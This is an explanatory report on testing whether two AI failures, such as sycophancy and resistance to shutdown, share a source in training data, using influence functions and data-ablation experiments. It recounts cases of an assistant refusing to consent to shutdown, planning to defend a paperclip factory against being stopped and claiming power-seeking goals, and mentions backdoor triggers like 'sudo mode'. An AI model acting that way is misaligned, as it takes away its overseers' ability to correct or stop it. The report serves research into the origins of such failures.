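# Tracing AI failures to shared training data: attribution and data ablation

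## Two failures, one source in the training data: how to test for it

A large language model learns to continue text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. These assistants can fail in ways their developers did not intend. Some agree with whatever opinion the user states (sycophancy), some give harmful advice, and some resist shutdown in test scenarios. Since a model learns nearly all of its behaviour from data, one can ask which data a given failure comes from and whether two failures share a source.

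If flattery and resistance to shutdown both come from the same few thousand documents, a developer can weaken both by deleting those documents. If they come from different documents, each needs its own fix, and fixing one gives no reason to expect the other to improve.

Two kinds of experiment can help show whether two failures share a source in the training data. Attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Data ablation means retraining the model with some data removed or added, and everything else held fixed, to see what changes. Few published experiments of either kind were designed to compare two failures, so most of the evidence on a common origin is indirect. Judging that evidence requires knowing what a direct test would look like.

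### The stages of training

A model is trained on data in several stages, and a failure can start in any of them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and they released the data for each stage. Most developers keep their training data private, so much of the tracing work has to be done on open families like this one.

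Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. For Olmo 3, it covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, much of it from web crawls. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality data on code, mathematics and general knowledge, plus some worked instructions. Olmo 3 also has a short stage on long documents so that the model can handle longer inputs.

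Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning, uses 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 preference pairs, a tiny amount of data next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

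The cost of an experiment also depends on the stage at which the suspected data entered training. Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about 9. A researcher can therefore test a suspected fine-tuning dataset by deleting it and repeating at most the last nine days, but testing suspected web pages requires starting training over.

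Researchers can look for the training stage responsible for a failure without retraining anything. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracts a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks sycophancy, then measures how strongly each stage's datasets activate it. This takes little compute and narrows the search. But a dataset can activate the direction strongly without having produced the failure, and determining whether it did requires a stricter definition of "comes from."

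### Origin as a counterfactual

A failure originates in a set of documents if it would have been weaker or absent had those documents been different. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes the company's attribution work on large models, starts from the same kind of question, namely how the trained model would change if the dataset contained one more copy of a given example.

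To make this exact, call the training data D and some part of it S. Then:

effect of S on failure A = (rate of A after training on D) − (rate of A after training on D without S)

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the term "leave-group-out effect" for the effect of removing a set S of training examples and retraining. When S is a single example, this is usually called the leave-one-out effect. Failures A and B have a common origin in S if S has a large effect on both.

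S has to be small for the claim to mean anything, because deleting the whole corpus would remove every failure along with everything else the model could do. *LMD3* (2024) uses the name "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific behaviours trace back to a specific set of examples, and points out that this belief implicitly assumes the set is small relative to the corpus. That assumption might not hold for a given failure. If documents throughout the corpus each contribute a little to it, there may be no small set for it to share with another failure.

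Two training runs on identical data can also produce models that answer the same question differently, so each rate in the formula should be an average over several runs. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), measuring the leave-one-out effect of a single example to within an error σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the error takes four times as many. Measuring the effect of all n examples in the corpus multiplies that number by n. This is why nobody traces a failure by retraining for each document, and why researchers developed methods that estimate the effect without retraining.

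Removing a set of documents S from the training data tests whether the model needed S to acquire the failure, while adding S to a clean corpus tests whether S is enough to produce it. If a corpus contains many equivalent sources of flattery, the model does not need any one of them to learn to flatter, though each might be enough.

### The overlap test and the removal test

The overlap test starts with a query for each failure, meaning the output or set of outputs whose origin the researcher wants to find. One query might be a hundred sycophantic answers, and the other a hundred answers in which the model resists shutdown. An attribution method then gives every training document an influence score for each query, which estimates how much the behaviour would change if the document counted slightly more or less in training. The score usually comes from an influence function, a formula that makes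 this estimate without retraining the model. The researcher ranks the documents by their scores for each failure, takes the top of each list, and calculates the overlap, which is the share of documents that appear on both.

In the removal test, the researcher deletes the shared documents, retrains the model, and checks whether both failures become less common. The researcher compares the result with a random-removal baseline, a model retrained after the same number of documents was removed at random. The removal test requires new training runs, but it measures the effect directly, whereas an overlap is based on estimated scores.

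Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this design in *Concept Influence*. They took four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half bad (wrong medical advice or insecure code, for example), and scored the examples for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples for a trait lowered that trait substantially. But their main results compare attribution methods, not the lists of highest-scoring examples for the two traits.

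### An invented example

Suppose a model trained on a corpus of 1,000,000 documents has two failures, flattery (failure A) and resistance to shutdown (failure B). The corpus, the model and every number that follows about them are invented.

The researcher takes the top 1,000 documents for A and the top 1,000 for B. If the lists were unrelated, each document on A's list would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being on B's, so the expected overlap would be one document. The researcher finds 300. Chance would produce an overlap of ten or more documents only about once in nine million tries, so luck does not explain the overlap.

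A bigger worry than luck is that influence scores favour certain documents for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) showed this for an image classifier. The five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images could have included up to 50,000 different images, but they included only 4,869. The same few images, often mislabelled or odd ones that the model predicted badly, kept recurring. Correcting the scores for each image's general effect on the model raised the number to 26,430.

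So the researcher needs a harmless control behaviour, similar to what epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines this as an outcome on which the treatment has no plausible effect, so any association with it must come from bias. The control has to be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. For attribution, this means its prompts and answers must match those for failure B in length and format. A control with one-word answers might share few documents with A simply because its answers are short, which would make an overlap of 300 look like stronger evidence than it is.

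Let control C be the habit of answering recipe questions with numbered steps. If C shares 250 of its top 1,000 documents with failure A, the 300 shared by A and B are weak evidence of a common origin, because most of them probably score high for anything the assistant does. It is better to check which of the 300 are also on C's list than to compare only the counts. If 240 are, only 60 remain as candidates for a common origin of the two failures. If C shares only 12 documents with A, it is worth running a removal test on the 300.

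Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran the best real version of this check in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, though they studied mathematics questions rather than failures. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for each question and correlated the scores between questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, pairs of questions about the slope of a line had an average correlation of 0.32. A control question that looked almost the same but gave the slope in the prompt had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the slope questions. Without controls, another result would have looked like evidence of a shared source. For a 35-billion-parameter model, questions about linear equations had an average correlation of 0.16 with one another, but only 34 of the 190 pairs exceeded the highest correlation with questions that needed no reasoning. Ruis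 and colleagues concluded that superficial features mainly explain the linear-equation result.

Back in the invented case, with C sharing 12 documents, the researcher retrains on three reduced corpora, several times each, and gets these average rates:

| Training corpus | Failure A | Failure B | Control C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 documents | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Without 300 random documents | 39% | 20% | 90% |
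| Without 300 documents on A's list only | 22% | 19% | 90% |
| Without the 300 shared documents | 15% | 8% | 89% |

Removing random documents changes no result by more than a point, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Deleting documents that scored high for A alone reduces A and leaves B unchanged. Deleting the shared documents cuts both failures by more than half, and the model still writes recipes in numbered steps. This is about as strong as the evidence gets, but it leaves 15% and 8% unexplained, so the 300 documents are a common source of the two failures but not the only source of either.

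The random baseline needs more than one run because the differences can be small. In a test on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned five times on each reduced dataset and measured perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 22.15 after removing 300 random documents and 23.05 after removing the 300 with the highest influence scores. Run-to-run differences were only about 0.05, but a single run of each could not have shown that the gap was large by comparison. For the invented example, five runs on each of four corpora make twenty trainings, which would cost $55 million at the price of Olmo 3. Anyone without that budget has to use a small model or delete only from the fine-tuning data.

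### Four ways to be misled

Redundant data can hide a shared origin. Suppose the 300 documents have 5,000 near-equivalents lower in the ranking. The researcher deletes the 300, the model learns the same things from the rest, and neither failure changes. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes the basic problem, which is that removing one point from a cluster can change little even when removing the whole cluster changes a lot. Adding up the scores of single documents does not solve it. In that study, the summed scores tended to underestimate the effect of removing the group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the sum can also overestimate the effect, since removing a set sometimes has less effect than removing only part of it.

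Sycophancy looks like a case of redundancy in the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained on random subsets of the preference data for Olmo 3's instruction-following models. About 75,000 examples were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without affecting it. Deleting a few hundred examples from such data will not reveal whether sycophancy shares a source with another failure. The remedy is to delete progressively larger amounts of data, or to add the suspected documents to a clean corpus.

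General damage produces the opposite mistake. If the deleted documents are the ones that taught the model to hold a conversation, both failures become less frequent because the model has become worse at everything. A random-removal control does not guard against this, because random documents are mostly ordinary and the documents ranked highest for influence are not. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues deleted the single training image that influence functions ranked highest, then retrained the model. Its errors across the whole training set changed about ten times as much as when they deleted the image that their corrected score ranked highest.

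Kowal and colleagues found that a failure and an ability can rise together. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on a public set of human-written conversations, its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Carelessly removing most of that data would lower the evil score but also lose the ability. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that one of their filters rated safest, the model again reached 67 for instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. These two outcomes would look the same in a removal experiment that reports only the failures, with no control behaviour and no test of ability.

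The same data may cause two failures through separate routes. For example, a forum archive might contain some pages where users praise one another's poems and others where they debate whether a machine should let people switch it off. Deleting the archive would weaken both flattery and resistance to shutdown. But the two failures may be unrelated inside the model, in which case a later fix aimed at flattery would not reduce resistance to shutdown. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that even two closely related behaviours, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively, were separable inside the models it studied, so a model may stop doing one and go on doing the other. The study did not trace either behaviour to data, but it does show that when two failures weaken together after data is removed, that is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Splitting the archive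 into pages and scoring them separately would help distinguish the routes.

Different data can evoke the same persona, a character the model has learned to play, with traits that tend to appear together. Suppose A's list is full of abusive posts and B's list is full of stories about scheming machines. The lists share no documents, but both strengthen the same villainous persona. The evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with several datasets and training methods, and found that one "toxic persona" feature controlled it most strongly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a similar result by Soligo and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets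 converged on nearly the same internal direction.

Neither result compares two failures of one model, so they establish only that separate data can produce the same outcome. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) calls it a leading account that personas form in pretraining and fine-tuning merely amplifies them. If so, whether two failures share a source depends on which training stage is tested. An overlap test on the fine-tuning data would find nothing in common, even though one on the pretraining data might find a great deal.

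### Reading the two results together

When the lists share no documents, the researcher can delete A's list alone and see whether B also falls. In the table, "overlap" means clearly more shared documents than the control behaviour has, and "both fall" means that both failures fall more than they do after random removal, with the model's other abilities intact.

| Overlap test | Removal test | What the pair supports |
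|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Both fall | A common origin in the deleted documents. The failures may still run through separate routes in the model. |
| Overlap | No joint fall | Redundant data elsewhere in the corpus, or influence scores that do not match what retraining does. |
| No overlap | Both fall | Something that both failures depend on and the scores missed, such as one persona that different documents feed. |
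| No overlap | No joint fall | Separate origins in the data scored. A common origin in another stage, or one spread thinly over the whole corpus, remains possible. |

Each row applies only to the model tested. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same bad-advice datasets. All of them became misaligned, but the most and least influential examples differed between models. A list of 300 shared documents found using one model may therefore be a poor guide to which documents to delete for another.

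## Influence functions and Anthropic's 2023 study of large models

The overlap test needs a score for every document, which is usually computed with influence functions. The statistician Frank Hampel developed them in 1974 to measure how much a single observation can change an estimate, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them up to language models with 52 billion parameters, when the largest network anyone had applied them to had about 300 million. The paper traces several outputs to training data, including an assistant's refusal to be shut down and its plan for a paperclip factory that fends off attempts to stop it.

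### Deriving the score

Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimize J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. The loss L(z, θ) is high when the model predicts example z badly. For now, we assume that training has reached the minimum of J.

The first step gives one example z a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. Setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a copy of z to the data, and setting it to −1/N is equivalent to deleting z.

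The second step asks how θ(ε) moves as ε grows. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the gradients (lists of slopes, one per parameter) must cancel:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. Each entry measures how fast the slope of J with respect to one parameter changes as another parameter moves.

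The third step brings in the behaviour. Let f(θ) be a number that measures it, such as the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇L, the direction of parameter change that makes the model worse at predicting z. The minus sign reverses it, so that the model gets better. H⁻¹ rescales this change according to how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter, and ∇f converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in behaviour.

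### A model with two parameters

An invented model has two parameters, u and v, and is trained on 100 documents. Its average loss is J = 2(u − 1)² + 0.25(v − 2)², and training ends at u = 1 and v = 2. The second derivatives are 4 for u and 0.5 for v, with no cross term, so inverting H only means taking 1/4 and 1/0.5. The loss curves more sharply in u than in v.

Two documents affect this model, which has two behaviours. Flattery increases equally with u and v, so its gradient is (1, 1). Resistance to shutdown decreases with u and increases with v, so its gradient is (−1, 1).

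| | Document X | Document Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Movement of (u, v) per unit of extra weight | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Influence on flattery | 0.5 | 2 |
| Influence on resistance to shutdown | −0.5 | 2 |

Document X has the larger gradient, so a shortcut that leaves out the Hessian and just multiplies the gradients would give X a score of 2 for flattery and Y a score of 1, which is the wrong order. The other documents constrain u strongly and v only weakly, so a small gradient on v changes the model more than a large gradient on u. Y is a common source of the two behaviours, while X increases flattery and slightly reduces the other.

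This case is small enough to check the formula against exact retraining. Let document Y's loss be 0.5(v − 3)², which gives the gradient in the table. The formula predicts that one extra copy of Y will move v by 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, and solving for the new minimum gives a movement of 0.0196. For a hundred extra copies, the formula predicts a movement of 2, but the true movement is 0.67. An influence function extrapolates in a straight line from the current model, so it is accurate for small changes to the data and can be far off for large ones.

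### The Hessian of a large model

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The derivation also fails because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and because a network with this many parameters has many equally good solutions, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a close relative, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvature. They then added a small constant to its diagonal to guarantee that it has an inverse. With these changes, the score estimates the effect of training the finished model a little further on z, with a penalty for drifting from its current parameters and outputs. They did not test how well this estimate matches the effect of retraining from scratch.

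Older methods approximated H⁻¹∇f iteratively, without constructing H. This often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every query. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) fits a compact approximation of H once and reuses it.

EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block by combining two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which together have only two million entries. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the approximated block. The eigenvalue correction keeps the main directions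 of the small matrices but uses real gradients to remeasure the variation along each one.

The researchers also simplified the calculation by basing the scores only on the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treating the attention layers as fixed. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they had to split each small matrix into two blocks to fit it in memory.

To validate the method, Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of the penalised further training on an 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC did about as well as the older approximation, and both beat the bare gradient comparison. For a query on how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained a relevant keyword, compared with 10 for bare gradients.

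### Searching a corpus too large to score

Once the Hessian is handled, the remaining computation is the gradient of every candidate document. Computing these gradients for a whole corpus is as expensive as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive implementation would repeat the computation for each query.

One solution is to filter first. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, a standard keyword-matching score that gives more weight to rare words, to pick the 10,000 passages most similar to the query, and computed influence only for those. The filter takes little compute but is poorly suited to the overlap test. As Grosse and colleagues point out, when two queries get different lists, the difference may come from the keyword matching. The filter also discards passages that are related to the query in theme but not in wording.

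The other way is query batching. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries, as long as the query vectors fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues heavily compressed the query vectors, which barely changed the scores and let them hold hundreds in memory at once. Every query is scored on the same passages, which is necessary for comparing two failures.

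For most experiments, Anthropic's researchers scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. That would be less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens. If 300 passages in such a corpus were the common source of two failures, a random scan of this size would miss all 300 about three times out of four. A scan can therefore show which kinds of text matter for a behaviour, but it is unlikely to find the particular documents to delete.

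### Sparsity, abstraction and word order

Influence is concentrated, though not in a handful of passages. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this crude measure understates the concentration. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the eight queries plotted for the largest model had a passage that reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the answers they studied came from the combined contributions of many examples, and only famous quotations led back to near-identical text.

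The kind of passage that ranked as most influential changed with model size. For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, one of the top passages for the 810-million-parameter model was a legal document about the clips on an elevator cable. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages worked through other math problems. Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that had ranked highest for the original query had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

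In a small model, two failed answers may share top training passages because both answers contain the same phrase, so an overlap found there may be weak evidence about a larger model.

The scores were also sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues made up the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, then measured how much invented training sentences influenced it. Sentences that gave the office first and the name second scored high, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. A passage of English followed by Mandarin scored 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, and the same passage with the languages swapped scored 0.030.

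They explain this by saying that a network processes earlier words in its lower layers and predicts later words in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one order does not necessarily teach it in the reverse order. They add that full training may generalise in ways that a local approximation misses. This is a reason to distrust low scores when tracing failures. A story that opens with a machine's refusal and only later reveals the request to switch it off could score close to zero for a shutdown query and still have shaped the model.

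### When the model speaks as an AI

Several queries came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's assistant. In one, a user says that the experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant answers that it enjoys living and does not consent. In another, the user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and suggests thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent", an allusion to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone else's expense. The assistant proposes acquiring resources, defending the factory against attempts to shut it down, and continuing until resources run out. In a third, the user asks what the assistant's goals are, and it answers that it wants to become superintelligent and gain power. In a fourth, by contrast, the assistant rejects a deal that would let it be slightly harmful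 now in exchange for being harmless later.

| Query | A top passage for the 810-million-parameter model | A top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of the Episcopal Church that uses the word "existing" | A science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why the crew must leave |
| Paperclips | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times | An essay on a video game about turning all matter into paperclips |
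| Goals | A page on hacking Minecraft servers, with advice to gather resources and survive | An essay on AI risk in which a robot sent for coffee disables its off switch |
| Harmful deal | An argument about parody that mentions a "race to the bottom" | An article on designing safe objectives for a cleaning robot |

Grosse and colleagues describe the largest model's most influential passages for the shutdown prompt as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with some desire for self-preservation. The ten passages they print are more mixed. Four feature an artificial mind: Hal, a list of canned chatbot replies about emotions, a household assistant that refuses to unlock the front door for its owner, and a forum thread with a visiting machine intelligence. In a fifth, aliens decide whether humanity may continue to exist, and in a sixth, a man dying of thirst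 faces a snake in the desert. The other four are a dialogue among geometric shapes, a polemic about American counter-terrorism, a dispute over a truck sale, and a legal argument about consent to the use of one's body. The legal argument has little to do with machines wanting to survive, and plausibly ranks high because the user asks for consent.

The researchers say that the top passages for the paperclips query were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Three of the five passages printed in the paper fit that description at least loosely: the essay on the paperclip game, a speculation that a self-aware machine might hide its abilities until it could protect itself, and an explanation of why an AI with almost any goal would seek power. The other two, a passage from the argument that people may be living in a computer simulation and an interview about abolishing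 suffering in a posthuman future, involve related ideas but are not about dangerous AI.

No passage appears on both the shutdown and paperclips printed lists, but lists of ten and five drawn from millions of passages would rarely share an entry even if the scores were clearly correlated. The shutdown list is mostly fiction and first-person voices, while the paperclips list is mostly essays. The themes do overlap. A machine that protects itself appears in the speculation about hidden abilities and is the central idea of the essay that ranked first for the goals query. Grosse and colleagues report that the paperclips and goals queries both drew on articles about AI risk, but those two answers are nearly the same failure, an assistant playing a power-seeking AI.

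The query about the harmful deal weakens the case for a common origin. The assistant answers it well, yet the most influential passage for the largest model is still about AI safety. Text about AI risk may rank high whenever an assistant discusses its own design, whether it behaves well or badly. This query could have been the harmless control that an overlap test needs, but the study did not use it that way. It also reported no overlap or correlation between queries, although computing one would have taken little compute with query batching.

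Grosse and colleagues asked whether the model was imitating characters from its training data or planning to achieve goals of its own. They took the most influential passages as support for imitation at an abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences. They called the evidence against planning weak, because if the model had learned to plan, the influence might be spread over so many examples that no passage about planning would reach the top of the ranking.

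Their claims about origin have other limits too. They scored only pretraining data, and on models smaller than the assistant that had given the answers. The scores are therefore evidence about how a model learns to give such an answer, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it. Anthropic named fine-tuning as the next thing to trace. The researchers also didn't delete the passages and retrain. Deletion might well have changed little, because four of the ten top passages in a random sample were stories of talking machines, and the rest of the corpus probably holds many more.

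One of the study's side experiments suggests that an overlap calculated on only the middle layers of the network would probably contain fewer coincidences of phrasing. Influence can be split by layer, and for the role-playing queries it was concentrated in the middle layers. When the researchers ranked passages for the goals query using only the upper third of the layers, the top passage was a management text about organisations that "survive and thrive", a phrase from the assistant's answer. When they used only the middle third, the top passage was the essay with the coffee robot.

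### Correlating scores across questions

A year later, Ruis and colleagues took the missing step in a correlation study of harmless questions. They applied the same EK-FAC method to two of Cohere's Command R models and scored one shared sample of passages for 80 questions per model. Half the questions required mathematical reasoning and half factual recall. Unlike a count of shared top documents, a correlation uses the whole ranking, so it needs no cut-off.

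Questions of the same mathematical type tended to correlate, but most pairs of factual questions did not, and neither did most pairs of reasoning questions of different types.

Ruis and colleagues report p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the correlated pairs, but with 5 million passages, a correlation of only 0.0025 would produce a p-value that small. The size of the correlations and the comparison with look-alike control questions are therefore much better evidence. The correlations were strongest for the slope questions in the larger model, and mostly absent for the controls.

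They also looked for shared documents by hand, which is the closest either study comes to an actual overlap count. For each of the 20 slope questions, they searched the top 100 passages for ones that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations. In the 35-billion-parameter model, 8 such passages appeared 51 times across the 20 lists. In the smaller model, 18 passages appeared 38 times. The larger model thus drew on fewer explanations and used each for more questions.

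Part of the shared influence came from the type of source. Passages from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were about ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data, and code was influential for all the mathematical tasks. Yet the scores for individual passages mostly did not correlate from one task to another. The shutdown and paperclip examples may be related in a similar way, through a genre of writing about AI, with few particular documents in common. A test that counts only shared documents would miss this, so it makes sense to compare the mix of sources as well.

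The same design would work for AI failures with little change. The 80 places could go to 20 flattering answers, 20 refusals to shut down, and 20 matched harmless answers for each failure. The correlation among the flattering answers would give a reasonable upper limit for the correlation between the two failures, and the harmless answers would show how much of that correlation comes from format.

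Such a test would have the same limits as the original. It could cover at most 80 questions, because all the query vectors must fit in memory during the only feasible pass over the data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the passages that matter most might be too rare to appear in their sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, partly because the top passages were so clearly relevant. It is a more serious concern for something as unusual as a machine resisting shutdown. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, so the test would miss a failure that starts there.

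### Scale and cost since then

Later work has mostly made attribution easier to run and less demanding of compute. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists LoGra, a more scalable form of influence function, among the methods that followed, and software libraries such as the one in *dattri-LLM* (2026) package attribution for large models. *STRIDE* (2026) claims that its method runs more than ten times faster than the best earlier ones. The largest model in its experiments had 1.38 billion parameters and was pretrained on 18.2 billion tokens. That model is far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model of 2023, but its whole training set is more than three times the size of the sample that Grosse and colleagues scanned.

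Attribution scores now take less computation, but it is still unclear which ones to trust. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain keyword search beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses to it on others.

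## Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

An influence score predicts what retraining would do, so it can be checked by retraining. The simplest check, leave-one-out retraining, compares an example's score with the change in behaviour after retraining without it. Repeating this for a few dozen examples gives a correlation between predictions and outcomes. But removing one example among many thousands changes a model very little, often by less than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

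Deleting many examples at once produces an effect large enough to measure. *Datamodels* (2022) trained image classifiers on random subsets of their data and found that a plain sum over the examples in a subset accurately predicted how the resulting network would behave. The standard check on attribution methods, the linear datamodelling score, builds on this idea:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
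2. Train on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by measured behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A result of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method can do well and still be wrong about the size of the changes, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. If deleting three groups of documents separately lowers flattery by 1, 2 and 20 points, a method that predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3 points still gets a result of 1.

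The check requires training many models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets for its language tasks and trained five models on each, 500 in all. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. With only one model per subset, training noise lowers even a good method's result, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this.

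The removal test also checks the scores, and it can be harder to pass than the linear datamodelling score. An example can rank near the top because it matters a great deal or because its score is overestimated. The examples that the researcher deletes therefore tend to include more overestimated scores than a random subset would.

### Looking for examples that ought to matter

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided retraining in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by using data whose influence they thought they knew. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They tested whether three gradient-based methods could find the training examples that should matter most for a given output. Their baseline, RepSim, ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal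 activations on them are to its activations on the query.

In one task, the methods had to find 20 harmful examples hidden among harmless ones. Another was to match a sentence or arithmetic problem to training examples of the same class. The third was to find the examples that had planted a backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode". The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was correct, using Llama 2.

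| Task | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 92.5 to 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1 to 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion, 5 classes | 26.7 to 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same grammar exercise, 10 classes | 14.0 to 39.0 | 100 |
| Same type of sum, 10 classes | 98.0 to 99.0 | 100 |
| Same backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 to 73.0 | 100 |
| Same backdoor, 5 triggers | 26.0 to 42.6 | 100 |

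For a harmful answer about insider trading, one influence method ranked an example about recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

How serious this is depends on whether the "correct" examples were the influential ones. There is good evidence that they were for the harmful data. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture, against 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group did cause the failure. For emotions and grammar, it is less clear that a model learns to label a joyful sentence mainly from other joyful sentences, and RepSim, which ranks examples by resemblance, has an advantage when the correct examples are defined by resemblance. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better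 models on emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on sums.

An overlap test depends on all the top entries in a ranking, not just the first. When 20 of 250 examples were harmful, a random list of 20 would contain 8% harmful examples on average. For Llama 2, the influence methods' top 20 contained about 14% harmful examples, and RepSim's contained 51%. For Mistral, even RepSim's top 20 contained only 16%. With lists this noisy, two failures could share a real source and show almost no overlap, or their lists could overlap because the same irrelevant examples rank high for everything.

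Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results.

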